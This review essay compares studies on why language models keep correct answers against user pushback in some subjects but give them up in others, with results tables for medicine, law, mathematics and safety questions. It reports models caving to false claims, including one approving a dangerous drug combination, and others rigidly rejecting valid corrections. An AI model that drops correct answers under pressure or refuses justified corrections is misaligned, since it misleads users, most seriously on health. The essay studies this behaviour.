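# Why language models hold firm against users in some domains but cave in others

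## What holding firm means, and three explanations for why it varies

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes give up a correct answer because a user disputes it, and they do so more readily on some subjects than others. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with the blood thinner warfarin. The model answers that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The user objects three times, more firmly each time, and the model keeps its answer. The same user then asks what year the Treaty of Nystad ended the Great Northern War. The model correctly answers 1721. The user insists on 1719, and the model apologises and agrees.

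A model may hold firm about warfarin but cave on the date of an eighteenth-century treaty because its developers, worried about medical harm, trained it to hold firm on drugs but not on treaties. If so, its firm answer about warfarin shows very little about how honest it is in general. Alternatively, the warfarin warning may have appeared thousands of times in the training text and the treaty's date far less often, in which case the difference has nothing to do with medicine as such. The contrast could also run the other way, with the model caving on medicine. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly warns against a dangerous drug combination and then approves it because the user insists.

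### The basic terms

Sycophancy means shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants without a good reason, but researchers often use the word more loosely. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to anything from agreeing with a false claim to praising the user too much. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts behaviour as sycophantic only if it compromises independent judgement, so warmth and politeness alone do not qualify. Agreeing with a user who is right does not count either. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is being sycophantic, but the same readiness to agree would be harmless if the user had said 6.

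Pushback is a user's message that disputes the model's answer or insists on another one. It may contain an argument or new evidence, or it may only express the user's confidence. Reversing a correct position when the user has offered no argument or evidence is one of the clearest cases of sycophancy. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours, moving from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback got the highest sycophancy score.

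*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) divides such concessions into flips and deference. In a flip, the model gives up a correct answer that it can reach by itself, while in deference it adopts the user's answer to a question that it cannot solve by itself. A single conversation often does not show which has happened, because a model can get the right answer once by luck. Researchers therefore also ask the model the question without any pushback, usually several times, to see whether it reliably answers correctly. The distinction matters for honesty because a model that defers has no reliable answer of its own to abandon, and its fault, if it has one, is failing to admit that it did not know.

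Even when a model favors the correct answer, it may do so strongly or weakly. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, treat a flip as the point where pressure outweighs the truth margin, which is how strongly the model favors the true answer over the false one when asked neutrally. They apply this only to verifiable claims, not to sycophancy about opinions, which have no correct answer.

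A refusal is different, because the model declines to comply or to endorse a claim, whether or not it has judged the claim false. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it does not provide the information the user requested, a definition that does not depend on truth. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals on safety grounds from those where the model lacks a capability or the request is underspecified. Refusals complicate any measure of firmness, because a model that replies "I can't advise on combining medicines" under pressure has not caved in, but it has not defended a correct answer either.

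### Why firmness is a virtue only when the model is right

A valid correction is pushback in which the user is right and the model was wrong. A model that never changed its answers would pass every test of resistance but repeat its mistakes throughout the conversation. In medicine, this could do as much harm as caving in, for instance if a doctor pointed out that a dosing guideline had changed and the model kept recommending the old dose.

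*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns this into two formal conditions. Let Q be a question, and let C and C′ be two pieces of context whose evidence supports opposite answers. Let P be pressure from someone claiming authority, and write π(· | P, C, Q) for the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible answers. The conditions are:

- Pressure independence: π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | no pressure, C, Q). Adding pressure, at any strength, leaves the answer where it was.
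- Evidence responsiveness: π(· | P, C, Q) ≠ π(· | P, C′, Q). Swapping the evidence changes the answer, with or without pressure.

A model that ignores everything the user writes meets the condition on pressure but fails the one on evidence. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) already treated accepting good persuasion as a skill to train alongside resisting bad persuasion, and *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) called a model stubborn if it rejects valid corrections.

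It is harder to judge a model that gives in to a user who is right but offers no evidence. Ye and colleagues class a change from a wrong to a right answer after pushback as non-sycophantic, which fits common sense. But without evidence, the model may have given in to pressure just as it does when it abandons a right answer, and the user happened to be right. *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models real clinical evidence when their first answer was wrong and pressure without evidence when it was right. To do well on both, a model must change its answer in the first case and keep it in the second.

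### How developers make a chat model

The rival explanations differ over which stage of training produces firmness. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the text and computing time. The model learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI publishes in full, and whose pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens. Nearly all of a model's information about subjects such as warfarin or the Great Northern War comes from this stage. The pretrained model can continue text but has no settled habit of answering questions.

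Developers then fine-tune the model on prompts paired with good replies, so that it learns to respond to instructions. One of the Olmo 3 models was fine-tuned on about 2.3 million of these pairs.

Developers next train the model on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. As *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains, developers use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which replies people will like. The chat model then generates replies, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the chat model directly on the compared pairs. With either method, if raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model will learn to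 agree. Many developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, where the reward depends on correctness rather than raters' preferences.

Developers do safety training largely by mixing a separate kind of data into the stages above. In the fairly typical recipe from *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), fine-tuning examples match harmful requests with refusals, and preference pairs mark a refusal as better than an unsafe answer to the same request. The recipe also includes short harmless requests with helpful replies. Without them, nearly every short request in the safety data would lead to a refusal, and the model might learn to refuse short requests in general.

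Data of this kind contain examples of a model declining to help with something dangerous, but not of it keeping a correct fact when a user disputes it. Safety training can therefore explain the firm answer about warfarin only if developers also trained the model on medical disputes, or if a habit of refusing dangerous requests extends to refusing dangerous falsehoods. Both are plausible, but neither follows from the existence of safety training.

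### What a safety-tuned domain is, and why outsiders have to guess

A domain is a subject area, such as medicine, history or personal relationships. It is safety-tuned if developers have deliberately trained the model to refuse, warn or resist on that subject, usually because a wrong answer could hurt someone. Medicine, self-harm and weapons are the usual candidates.

Outsiders can rarely confirm this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and training data was among the least disclosed subjects. Even an open training recipe can leave gaps. For the Olmo 3 model trained on 2.3 million examples, Ettinger and colleagues list three safety datasets that supply about 90,000 of the prompts, or 4%. The list has categories for mathematics,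 coding and safety but none for medicine, so someone would have to sort the prompts to find out how much of the safety data is medical.

Companies publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, and these include both general principles and topic-specific rules. Ye and colleagues trace the wording on sycophancy through successive versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public statement of how its models should behave. The February 2025 version included a rule that the model should not change its stance on any subject merely to agree with the user. The October 2025 version kept this rule and added a passage on mental health, under which the model should affirm a person's feelings without affirming ungrounded beliefs. Neither passage describes the data OpenAI trained on.

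Researchers have to infer safety tuning from the stakes of a subject, or from a model's warnings and referrals to a doctor. The reasoning becomes circular if they conclude that medicine is safety-tuned because models hold firm on it, and then cite that firmness as evidence that tuning causes firmness.

### Three explanations

**A general disposition to honesty.** The model may tend to stand by what it takes to be true, whatever the subject and whoever objects. Pretraining on human writing gives a model many characters to imitate, and later training might strengthen an honest one instead of adding separate rules for each topic. Some developers aim for something like this. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes training on documents that demonstrate careful thinking about principles, as well as on sample conversations. Differences between domains seem to count against this explanation,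 but the disposition could vary in strength and compete with a pull towards agreement, which is stronger when a user is upset about a relationship than when they have a date wrong. Firmness should then depend on the strength of that pull, not on which topics developers worried about.

One explanation is that the model has learned **rules for particular topics** and holds firm when agreeing with the user would break one. Yang and colleagues call such a rule a guardrail. Their examples include rules against asserting an exact figure for something nobody has measured and against taking sides on a contested policy. A rule can cover only part of a subject. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) sets out to train a model to refuse a harmful subset of requests within a broader topic while still answering the rest. A model could therefore hold firm on drug interactions but cave on anatomy, even though both belong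 to medicine.

**The model holds firm on what it knows well and can easily check, whatever the topic.** Recalling a familiar fact takes one step, but refuting a wrong solution to a long logic puzzle may take many, and a model that cannot manage them has only the user's confidence to go on. Yang and colleagues call the amount of work a check takes the "verification cost". The same model would look firm on medicine in a test full of well-known drug warnings and weak in a test full of difficult diagnoses, with no difference in its honesty or safety training.

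### What each explanation predicts

The table lists what a researcher should see if one explanation accounted for all the variation. The last row covers transfer, the effect of training in one domain on behaviour in domains left out of the training.

| Test | General disposition | Topic rules | Knowledge and checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple facts in untuned domains | Model keeps them, about as firmly as equally familiar medical facts | Model often drops them, although it knows them | Model keeps them |
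| Hard questions in safety-tuned domains | Model keeps answers it has worked out and otherwise admits doubt | Model holds out or refuses, even where it cannot solve the question | Model yields about as often as on equally hard questions elsewhere |
| Valid corrections in safety-tuned domains | Model accepts them when the evidence is good | Model often rejects them along with false ones | Model accepts those it can check, and those that contradict a weakly held answer |
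| Training in one domain, testing in another | Firmness spreads widely | Firmness stays close to the trained topic | Firmness spreads if the model learned to check claims, but not if it only learned facts |

The prediction about valid corrections needs a qualification under topic rules. Most safety rules favor caution, so a model following one should readily accept a correction that a drug is more dangerous than it had said, but resist a correction that a drug is safer, even if both corrections are true and equally well supported. The other two explanations don't predict this difference.

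No single row is enough to choose between the explanations. A model that holds firm on simple facts in every domain fits both a general disposition and the knowledge explanation. Wide transfer also fits both if the training happened to teach checking. Plain stubbornness would also look like a general disposition until someone offered the model a valid correction.

The explanations can also be true together. Yang and colleagues combine two of them. In their framework, the chance that a model adopts the user's answer depends on the verification cost, whether a guardrail applies, the model and the type of pressure, and each factor can change the effect of the others. A general disposition could also play a role. The model in the warfarin example may have learned the interaction thoroughly, have a rule against endorsing dangerous drug combinations and be disposed to honesty, and any one of these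 would be enough to produce the same firm answer.

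## Experiments that apply the same pressure in several domains

The most direct test of the safety-tuning explanation is to put the same pressure on a model in several domains and compare how often it gives in. If developers have trained resistance topic by topic, models should be firmest where a wrong answer could hurt someone. Six studies from 2025 and 2026 made such comparisons. Two support the explanation, at least at first sight, and four give it little or no support.

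### Safety questions against knowledge questions

The best support comes from *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, published in August 2025. It describes DuET-PD, a test in which nine models answered two sets of multiple-choice questions. The 650 knowledge questions cover 13 subjects and come from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional questions. The 472 safety questions come from SALAD-Bench, a collection of questions about dangerous, illegal or offensive matters in which one option is the safe reply.

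The procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers the question without any pressure.
2. If the answer is right, a simulated user argues for a wrong option. If it is wrong, the user argues for the right one.
3. The user sends three messages, each stating that a particular option is correct.
4. After each message the researchers ask the original question again. They leave this check out of the conversation, so it cannot affect the next turn.

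The researchers ran this seven times for each question. In six runs the user backed up the claim with an argument, such as statistics, an expert's endorsement or an appeal to fear, and in the seventh only repeated it. GPT-4o-mini wrote most of the arguments, including made-up evidence for the wrong answers.

The table gives the results after three turns, averaged over the seven runs. "Gave up" is the share of initially right answers that the model abandoned, and "accepted" is the share of initially wrong answers that it corrected. All figures are percentages.

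| Model | Knowledge: right at start | Knowledge: gave up | Knowledge: accepted | Safety: right at start | Safety: gave up | Safety: accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.9 | 51.1 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 12.5 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.1 | 71.3 | 96.4 | 75.2 | 24.4 | 63.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.4 | 96.7 | 98.7 | 72.0 | 94.2 | 71.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.5 | 95.2 | 98.3 | 75.4 | 80.6 | 90.5 |
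| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.7 | 89.7 | 97.6 | 69.9 | 75.1 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 40.0 | 67.8 | 85.0 | 54.5 | 44.1 | 32.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31.5 | 83.1 | 94.5 | 71.8 | 66.5 | 47.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24.2 | 73.3 | 88.0 | 54.7 | 45.6 | 28.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41.5 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 74.6 | 26.6 | 61.1 |
| Mean | 38.9 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 70.4 | 52.2 | 54.2 |

Every model abandoned a smaller share of its initially correct answers on safety than on knowledge. GPT-4o abandoned about one in eight on safety and about half on knowledge, where it kept 48.9%. The paper also reports that GPT-4o kept its correct stance in only 27.32% of knowledge cases, but that figure is a share of all the knowledge questions, including those it got wrong at the start.

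The gap varies by model. Gemma 2 was about 59 points firmer on safety, while Llama 3.1 was only 2.5 points firmer. In all three open families with two versions in the table, the newer version gave up more right answers on safety than the older one. The researchers suspect that more extensive preference training had made the newer models more agreeable. If so, any safety training those models received did not prevent them from becoming more agreeable.

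GPT-4o accepted 85.3% of valid corrections on knowledge but only 26.3% on safety. The low rate on safety looks more like rigidity than honesty.

The pattern doesn't look much like a safety rule either. On SALAD-Bench the right answer is always the safe option, so every valid correction pushed the model towards caution and every misleading message pushed it away. A rule that favours caution should have made corrections easy to accept. Yet GPT-4o mostly kept its answer under both kinds of pressure, and five of the seven open models switched more readily to an unsafe option than to the safe one. The GPT-4o result is tentative, because the model got only about 70 of the safety questions wrong, and the few questions that a strong model misses may include some whose official answer is debatable.

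### Are the two sets equally hard?

The nine models initially got 70.4% of the safety questions right but only 38.9% of the knowledge questions. MMLU-Pro questions can have ten options, and many need several steps of reasoning, but the models had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. In one history example, Llama 3.1 gave its own first choice a probability of only 18%, and an answer with such a low probability takes little pressure to change.

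The results for separate subjects show the effect of difficulty within the knowledge set. Averaged over the models, biology had the highest starting accuracy (61.5%), and models gave up 55.3% of their right answers there. In physics they began with 22.7% and gave up 75.2%. The rank correlation between a subject's starting accuracy and its firmness, worked out from the 13 averages, is about 0.75, where 1 would mean identical rankings. (These subject averages are lower than the averages in the main table, so their order is more useful than their level.)

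If topic-by-topic safety training makes models firmer, the effect should show up in health. Models gave up 62.8% of their right answers on health, compared with 64.9% across all knowledge subjects. Health ranks fourth of 13 subjects for starting accuracy and fifth for firmness, so its firmness is about what we would expect from its difficulty alone.

Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the two benchmarks. The hardest SALAD-Bench category, socioeconomic harms, had a starting accuracy only ten points above biology's, but models abandoned 36.4% of their correct answers there, 19 points less than in biology. The most likely other reason is the kind of answer the safety questions call for. One SALAD-Bench question asks how to open a bank account under a fake identity. Two options describe ways to do it, and the correct option suggests seeing a financial adviser instead. A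 model that keeps the correct answer is declining to help with fraud rather than defending a fact against someone who disputes it.

DuET-PD is therefore decent evidence that some models from 2023 and 2024 maintained refusals better than facts. It provides no evidence that they maintained medical facts better than other facts of similar difficulty.

### Invented drugs and invented countries

An experiment from May 2026 seems to support topic-by-topic training more directly. An independent researcher asked eight models about things that do not exist, such as the capital of a made-up country. The system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) varied the pressure to answer from none to a threat. On geography, the models declined to make something up 87.6% of the time without pressure and 53.7% of the time under a strong instruction always to answer.

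The researcher then asked the models about invented drugs, court cases and hardware under the same strong instruction. On average, the models' resistance was about 22 points higher than on geography. The researcher attributed the difference to safety training in medical, legal and technical subjects.

The result is shaky, mainly because of how the answers were scored. A pattern-matching program scored the geography answers, but it worked badly on the new subjects, so the researcher relied on a language model as judge there. The program and the judge agreed barely more than chance on the new subjects, with a kappa of 0.078 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the change in scoring method.

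The sample was also small. The tests outside geography produced 360 responses across all models and conditions. Each model's resistance score under the strong instruction seems to rest on 14 responses covering three subjects. If so, a single response moves the score by seven points. Five of the eight models scored 57.1%, which is 8 out of 14, and DeepSeek V3 scored 78.6%, which is 11 out of 14. Weighting all responses equally, rather than all models, shrinks the gap from about 22 points to about 17.

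The experiment measures willingness to fabricate, so even a solid result would not show whether models keep a correct answer when a user disputes it. The drug did not exist, so the models had no correct answer to give up, and no user disputed anything they had said. A rule against inventing medical facts could raise resistance here without helping a model defend a correct description of a real drug. Resistance on medical, legal and technical questions also fell from 70.5% to 44.8% when the system prompt added a threat, while on geography it fell by only two points.

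### Two studies in which medicine is weaker

*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found the reverse of what we would expect from safety tuning. It tested six models from 2024 on yes-or-no questions from BoolQ (general facts), PubMedQA (findings of biomedical research) and LatentHatred (whether social media posts express veiled hatred). The models faced up to four turns of persuasion, with a hidden check after each turn as in DuET-PD.

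In this study, robustness is 100% minus the share of questions that the model answered correctly at first and incorrectly at the end. The table shows robustness under the standard form of persuasion.

| Model | General facts (BoolQ) | Medical research (PubMedQA) | Veiled hatred (LatentHatred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 |
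| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 |
| Mean | 43.5 | 18.0 | 37.7 |

Five of the six models were least robust on medical questions, and the sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, was even less robust on veiled hatred. The scoring does not explain the low medical scores, because it counts a question as robust if the model answered it wrong from the start. The models probably knew less about medical research than about general facts, so this rule probably raised their scores more in medicine.

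Huang and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by keeping only the questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence. But GPT-4o was not one of the six models tested, and a question that is easy for it may be hard for a model with 3 billion parameters. The filter also selects for confidence, which is not quite the same as knowledge.

A PubMedQA question might ask whether a treatment improved an outcome in a particular study. Few texts discuss the answer and a model can't work it out by reasoning, so the knowledge explanation predicts that the model will yield. A wrong answer also wouldn't trigger most safety rules, because the question doesn't ask what a patient should take. This experiment is therefore good evidence against the idea that medicine as a whole has special protection, but it doesn't show whether models have narrower rules about doses or dangerous drug combinations.

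No single explanation easily fits the results on hatred. The researchers suggest that safety training made GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen model firm on the subject, but the larger Qwen model scored 41 points lower than the smaller one. Whether a post expresses hatred is also partly a matter of judgement, so some of the changed answers may not have been errors.

Models also did badly on medicine in *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), which compared it with only one other domain. The study tested 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions of the sort that patients ask. The models then faced four rebuttals of increasing strength. The simplest said only that the answer was wrong, and the later ones added a claim of expertise, then a justification, then a citation with an abstract. Half of the rebuttals followed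 the model's answer in the same conversation, and half were standalone messages that anticipated it.

The study's best-known figure, sycophancy in 58.19% of cases, is a poor measure of caving in because about three quarters of those cases were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, after a rebuttal that argued for the right answer. Based on the counts that Fanous and colleagues give, models changed from a right answer to a wrong one more often in medicine (about 27.5% of responses, 1,719 of 6,240) than in algebra (about 5.8%, 531 of 9,104).

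Those percentages include questions that the models initially got wrong, and there were many of these in algebra. Excluding the responses that went from wrong to right gives a minimum for the share of right answers lost, about 12% for algebra and 39% for medicine. The true shares are higher, but they can't be calculated from the published counts, so the true gap could be narrower or wider than the gap between these minimums.

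Algebra and medicine differ in more than subject matter. A model can redo an algebra problem when someone disputes its answer, but it has no comparable way to recheck a description of symptoms. Marking is also simpler in algebra, where an answer either matches the solution or doesn't. For medicine, a language model had to judge whether a paragraph of advice still agreed with a reference text, and a single physician checked 20 of those judgements. The researchers also dropped responses that were irrelevant or refused to answer, which left about half of the medical responses and three quarters of the algebra ones. If safety training made models refuse medical questions under pressure, part of its effect would be missing from the data.

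### Thirteen subjects and a false expert

Comparisons of two or three datasets have this problem because each dataset has its own format and difficulty. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) reduced it by taking all its questions from one benchmark. It used 1,302 four-option questions in 13 subjects from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, and asked each one twice, the second time with an added sentence in which the user claimed to be an expert and endorsed a wrong option. The "follow rate" is the share of questions on which the model then chose that option.

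The follow rate across the 22 models ranged from 94% for a small Qwen model to 4% for GPT-5. The table shows the rate for six of the subjects and four OpenAI models, in order of release.

| Subject | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 98.0 | 22.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| International law | 94.2 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Professional law | 93.0 | 19.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 |
| Professional medicine | 76.0 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
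| College medicine | 68.0 | 13.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Elementary mathematics | 43.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| All 13 subjects | 80.3 | 16.1 | 10.2 | 3.6 |

Global facts were the weakest subject for all four models, and elementary mathematics was the strongest. Celebi and colleagues sort the subjects into three classes of risk. The classes match GPT-4's results, so they describe one model from 2023, although the paper presents them as averages over all the models. The follow rates are above 85% in the highest class and 60% to 80% in the middle one, which is too high for such averages because the average over the 22 models and all subjects is only about 38%.

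The ranking of subjects offers little support for safety tuning as the explanation. Most of the models are slightly firmer than average on medicine, which fits that explanation, but the effect is small. Law is among the subjects where models are least firm, even though bad legal advice can also do serious harm. They are firmest on elementary mathematics, where the stakes are lowest.

Knowledge and ease of checking fit the results better. A model can recompute a sum, but it either remembers an obscure statistic or doesn't. The users' claimed credentials support this explanation, because models gave in most often on global facts, where the credentials were weakest. There the user claimed only to have researched the topic extensively. In the anatomy prompts the user claimed to be a board-certified anatomist with over a decade of teaching, and in the abstract algebra prompts a professor with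 15 years of research experience.

International law fits less well. GPT-4 answered about 85% of those questions correctly when asked neutrally, but still followed the false expert on 94%. The follow rate can't show whether GPT-4 had low confidence in its correct answers or was strongly influenced by a lawyer's authority.

The follow rate has a more basic flaw for newer models. It counts questions on which the model had already chosen the same wrong option before the user said anything. GPT-5 followed the user on 47 questions. On 35 of them it had already made the same mistake, on 5 it switched from a different wrong answer, and on 7 it gave up a right answer. Those 7 were out of about 1,200 right answers, whereas GPT-4 gave up 698 of 939. The differences between subjects in GPT-5's column therefore mostly reflect how often it was wrong anyway. In later experiments, models from 2026 also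 rarely give up simple facts.

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 followed users more often on harder questions. The 2026 conference version of *PARROT* added 100 open-ended questions from GPQA, a set of very difficult science problems. GPT-5 answered 58% of them correctly, and its follow rate rose to 14%, from 4% on the easier benchmark. GPT-4.1's follow rate rose from 10% to 27%. The format changed along with the difficulty, and some of these cases may again be mistakes that the models would have made anyway.

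### School subjects under three kinds of pressure

How firmly models hold their position would vary somewhat between subjects even without safety training. A tutoring study from May 2026 gives a rough idea of how much, because it tested ordinary school misconceptions, such as common errors about force and motion. In *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 tutor a simulated student in six subjects. The student stated a misconception, the tutor replied, and the student pushed back in one of three ways: citing class notes or a teacher, asking not to be told they were wrong, or defending the error with advanced jargon that did not apply at that level.

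The tutors gave in to the misconception in 14.1% of cases. They gave in most often in chemistry (17.5%), followed by economics (16.9%), and least often in biology (10.4%). The rates for mathematics, physics and computer science were around 13%. The highest and lowest rates differ by seven percentage points, though the subjects have no obvious difference in safety training.

A few misconceptions accounted for most of the failures within each subject, so a different selection could well have changed the ranking of subjects. The kind of pressure mattered more than the subject. On economics questions, GPT-5.2 gave in to 28.6% of emotional pleas, in which users asked not to be told they were wrong, but only 4.8% of the misplaced jargon. Claude gave in to jargon on 30.2% of the chemistry questions and to emotional pleas on only 3.2% of the physics questions. Economics would therefore look like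 GPT-5.2's weak subject in a study that used only emotional pleas, but one of its stronger subjects in a study that used only jargon.

Even the seven-point spread is uncertain, because it is hard to say when a kind reply becomes a concession. With GPT-5.2 as judge, none of its own replies counted as concessions, while 14.1% did with Claude as judge. Kasneci and Kasneci settled the 530 disputed cases by hand and sided with the stricter judgement in 520 of them. They also reviewed a sample of replies that both judges had passed and judged about one in ten to be concessions. The scoring error may be as large as the difference between chemistry and biology.

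### Why the rankings disagree

The table compares the six studies. The models tested date from 2026 or earlier, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since released newer generations. The percentages therefore show how those models behaved and which comparisons are informative, but not how firm current models are.

| Study | Models | Domains | Pressure | Firmest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
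| *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* | Nine, from 2023–24 | Safety and 13 knowledge subjects | Three turns of assertion and argument | Safety | Knowledge, especially engineering |
| Invented-things experiment (May 2026) | Eight, from 2024–26 | Geography; medicine, law and technology | Instructions in the system prompt | Medicine, law and technology | Geography |
| Huang and colleagues | Six, from 2024 | General facts, medical research, veiled hatred | Up to four turns of persuasion | General facts | Medical research |
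| Celebi and colleagues | 22, up to 2025 | 13 academic subjects | One claim by a false expert | Elementary mathematics | Global facts |
| Fanous and colleagues | Three, from 2024 | Algebra and medical advice | Four rebuttals of rising strength | Algebra | Medical advice |
| Kasneci and Kasneci | Two, from late 2025 | Six school subjects | Authority, emotion or jargon | Biology | Chemistry |

Models' firmness on medical questions is near average in DuET-PD, slightly above average in PARROT and the lowest of any domain in two other studies. Part of the reason is that the medical questions differ greatly between studies. DuET-PD and PARROT use exam questions, whose answers appear in many textbooks. PubMedQA's questions are about the findings of research papers, and SycEval's call for a paragraph of advice. A model may know the material for one of these kinds of question much better than for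 another.

Medicine's rank also depends on which domains it is compared with. Models look less firm in medicine than in algebra, because they can recheck algebra, but firmer than they do on obscure facts about the world. Both differences can be explained without assuming that safety training plays a role, though neither rules it out.

The two studies that seem to favour the safety-tuning explanation differ from the other four in what counts as a firm answer. On SALAD-Bench the firm answer is the safe option, which is often a refusal to help, and in the experiment with invented drugs it is a refusal to make something up. In the other four studies the model mostly has to keep a claim that is true. Safety training mostly teaches refusal, so models might hold to refusals more firmly than to facts. But the safety-tuning explanation is broader than that. It requires models to defend true medical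 claims more firmly than equally familiar and equally checkable claims about history or geography, and none of the six studies matched its questions for familiarity and checkability.

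## Experiments within medicine

If developers had protected medicine as a whole, models should be about equally firm on most medical questions, or firmest where a mistake does the most harm. Experiments within medicine can test this without comparing it with other subjects. In seven such experiments, all from 2026, the share of answers that models gave up ranged from under 1% to over 90%.

### A false claim before and after the answer

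The largest experiment used questions that ordinary people ask about health. Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They drew 500 questions from MedQuAD, a collection of questions and answers from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. For each question another model wrote one plausible false claim, and a physician confirmed that it was false. The researchers then varied four things:

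- who the user claimed to be: a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician
- the evidence for the claim: none, one invented article, or invented guidelines with the backing of several experts
- the timing: in the user's first message, or as a challenge after the model had answered
- whether the system prompt contained the verified answer

One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, judged all the responses. Its ratings closely matched those of two human raters on a sample of about 480 (a kappa of 0.87). The analysis of challenges included only trials in which the model's first answer was right.

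Models gave in to 6.99% of the challenges, but to only 2.53% of the false claims that came in the first message. The models had answered correctly just before each challenge, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference. Scoring may explain some of it, because a first response counted only if it adopted the false claim, while a response to a challenge also counted if it substantially walked back the right answer. SycEval, which used the same source of medical questions, had found more sycophancy when the claim came first.

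The rate after a challenge ranged from 0.4% for GPT-OSS-120B to 14.1% for a version of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. It rose with the user's claimed expertise, from 5.1% for laypeople to 9.0% for physicians. It fell when the user cited invented evidence, from 8.7% with no source to 5.7% with several, although the same evidence raised the rate when it came in the first message. Ping and colleagues suggest a model that has already answered can use its reasoning to check the user's source. But the challenges also differed in wording, and the one without evidence ended with a question about whether the model was sure of its previous answer, which may itself invite a retraction.

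The written reasoning of two of the models fits that suspicion. Sycophancy stayed below 2% when little of the reasoning was about the model's own earlier answer, and reached about 77% in the few cases where more than 40% of the reasoning was about that answer. This focus on the earlier answer could be either a cause or an effect of the sycophancy, since a model that has begun to concede will naturally write about its mistake.

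### Questions varied more than models

The type of question made a large difference. The table gives the sycophancy rate for each type, in per cent, with both timings combined.

| Type of question | Number of questions | All trials | Verified answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemiology and risk factors | 45 | 16.6 | 13.7 |
| Symptoms and diagnosis | 93 | 5.5 | 4.9 |
| Causes and genetics | 108 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
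| Treatment and management | 102 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Overview and outlook | 152 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Questions about epidemiology and risk factors, such as how many people have a given disease, made up 9% of the total but produced roughly 30% of the concessions.

To compare questions with models, Ping and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each question and each model its own level of susceptibility:

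log(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + role + evidence + verified answer + u + v

Here p is the probability of giving in, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The term u varies by question and v by model. A question one standard deviation more susceptible than average has e^σ times the average odds, where σ is the standard deviation of u. For challenges, this multiplier was 16 for questions and 5.6 for models. For claims in the first message, it was 67 for questions and 3.2 for models.

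These multipliers apply to odds, not percentages. If an average model gives in on an average question 1% of the time, its odds of giving in are 1 to 99. On a question one standard deviation more susceptible, the same model's odds rise to 16 to 99, or about 14%. For a model one standard deviation more susceptible, the odds on an average question are 5.6 to 99, or about 5%.

The figure for models is based on only five models, so a different five could change it considerably. The figure for questions also reflects how believable the false claims were, since each question came with only one and some were surely more believable than others.

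The weakness on epidemiology partly fits the knowledge explanation, because a model can't work out a disease's prevalence by reasoning. But the rate was still 13.7% when the verified answer was in the prompt, so failure to recall the figure can't be the only reason. Models may treat such figures as open to revision, and so accept a new one more readily than a new account of what a disease does.

### Scans, antibiotics and opioids

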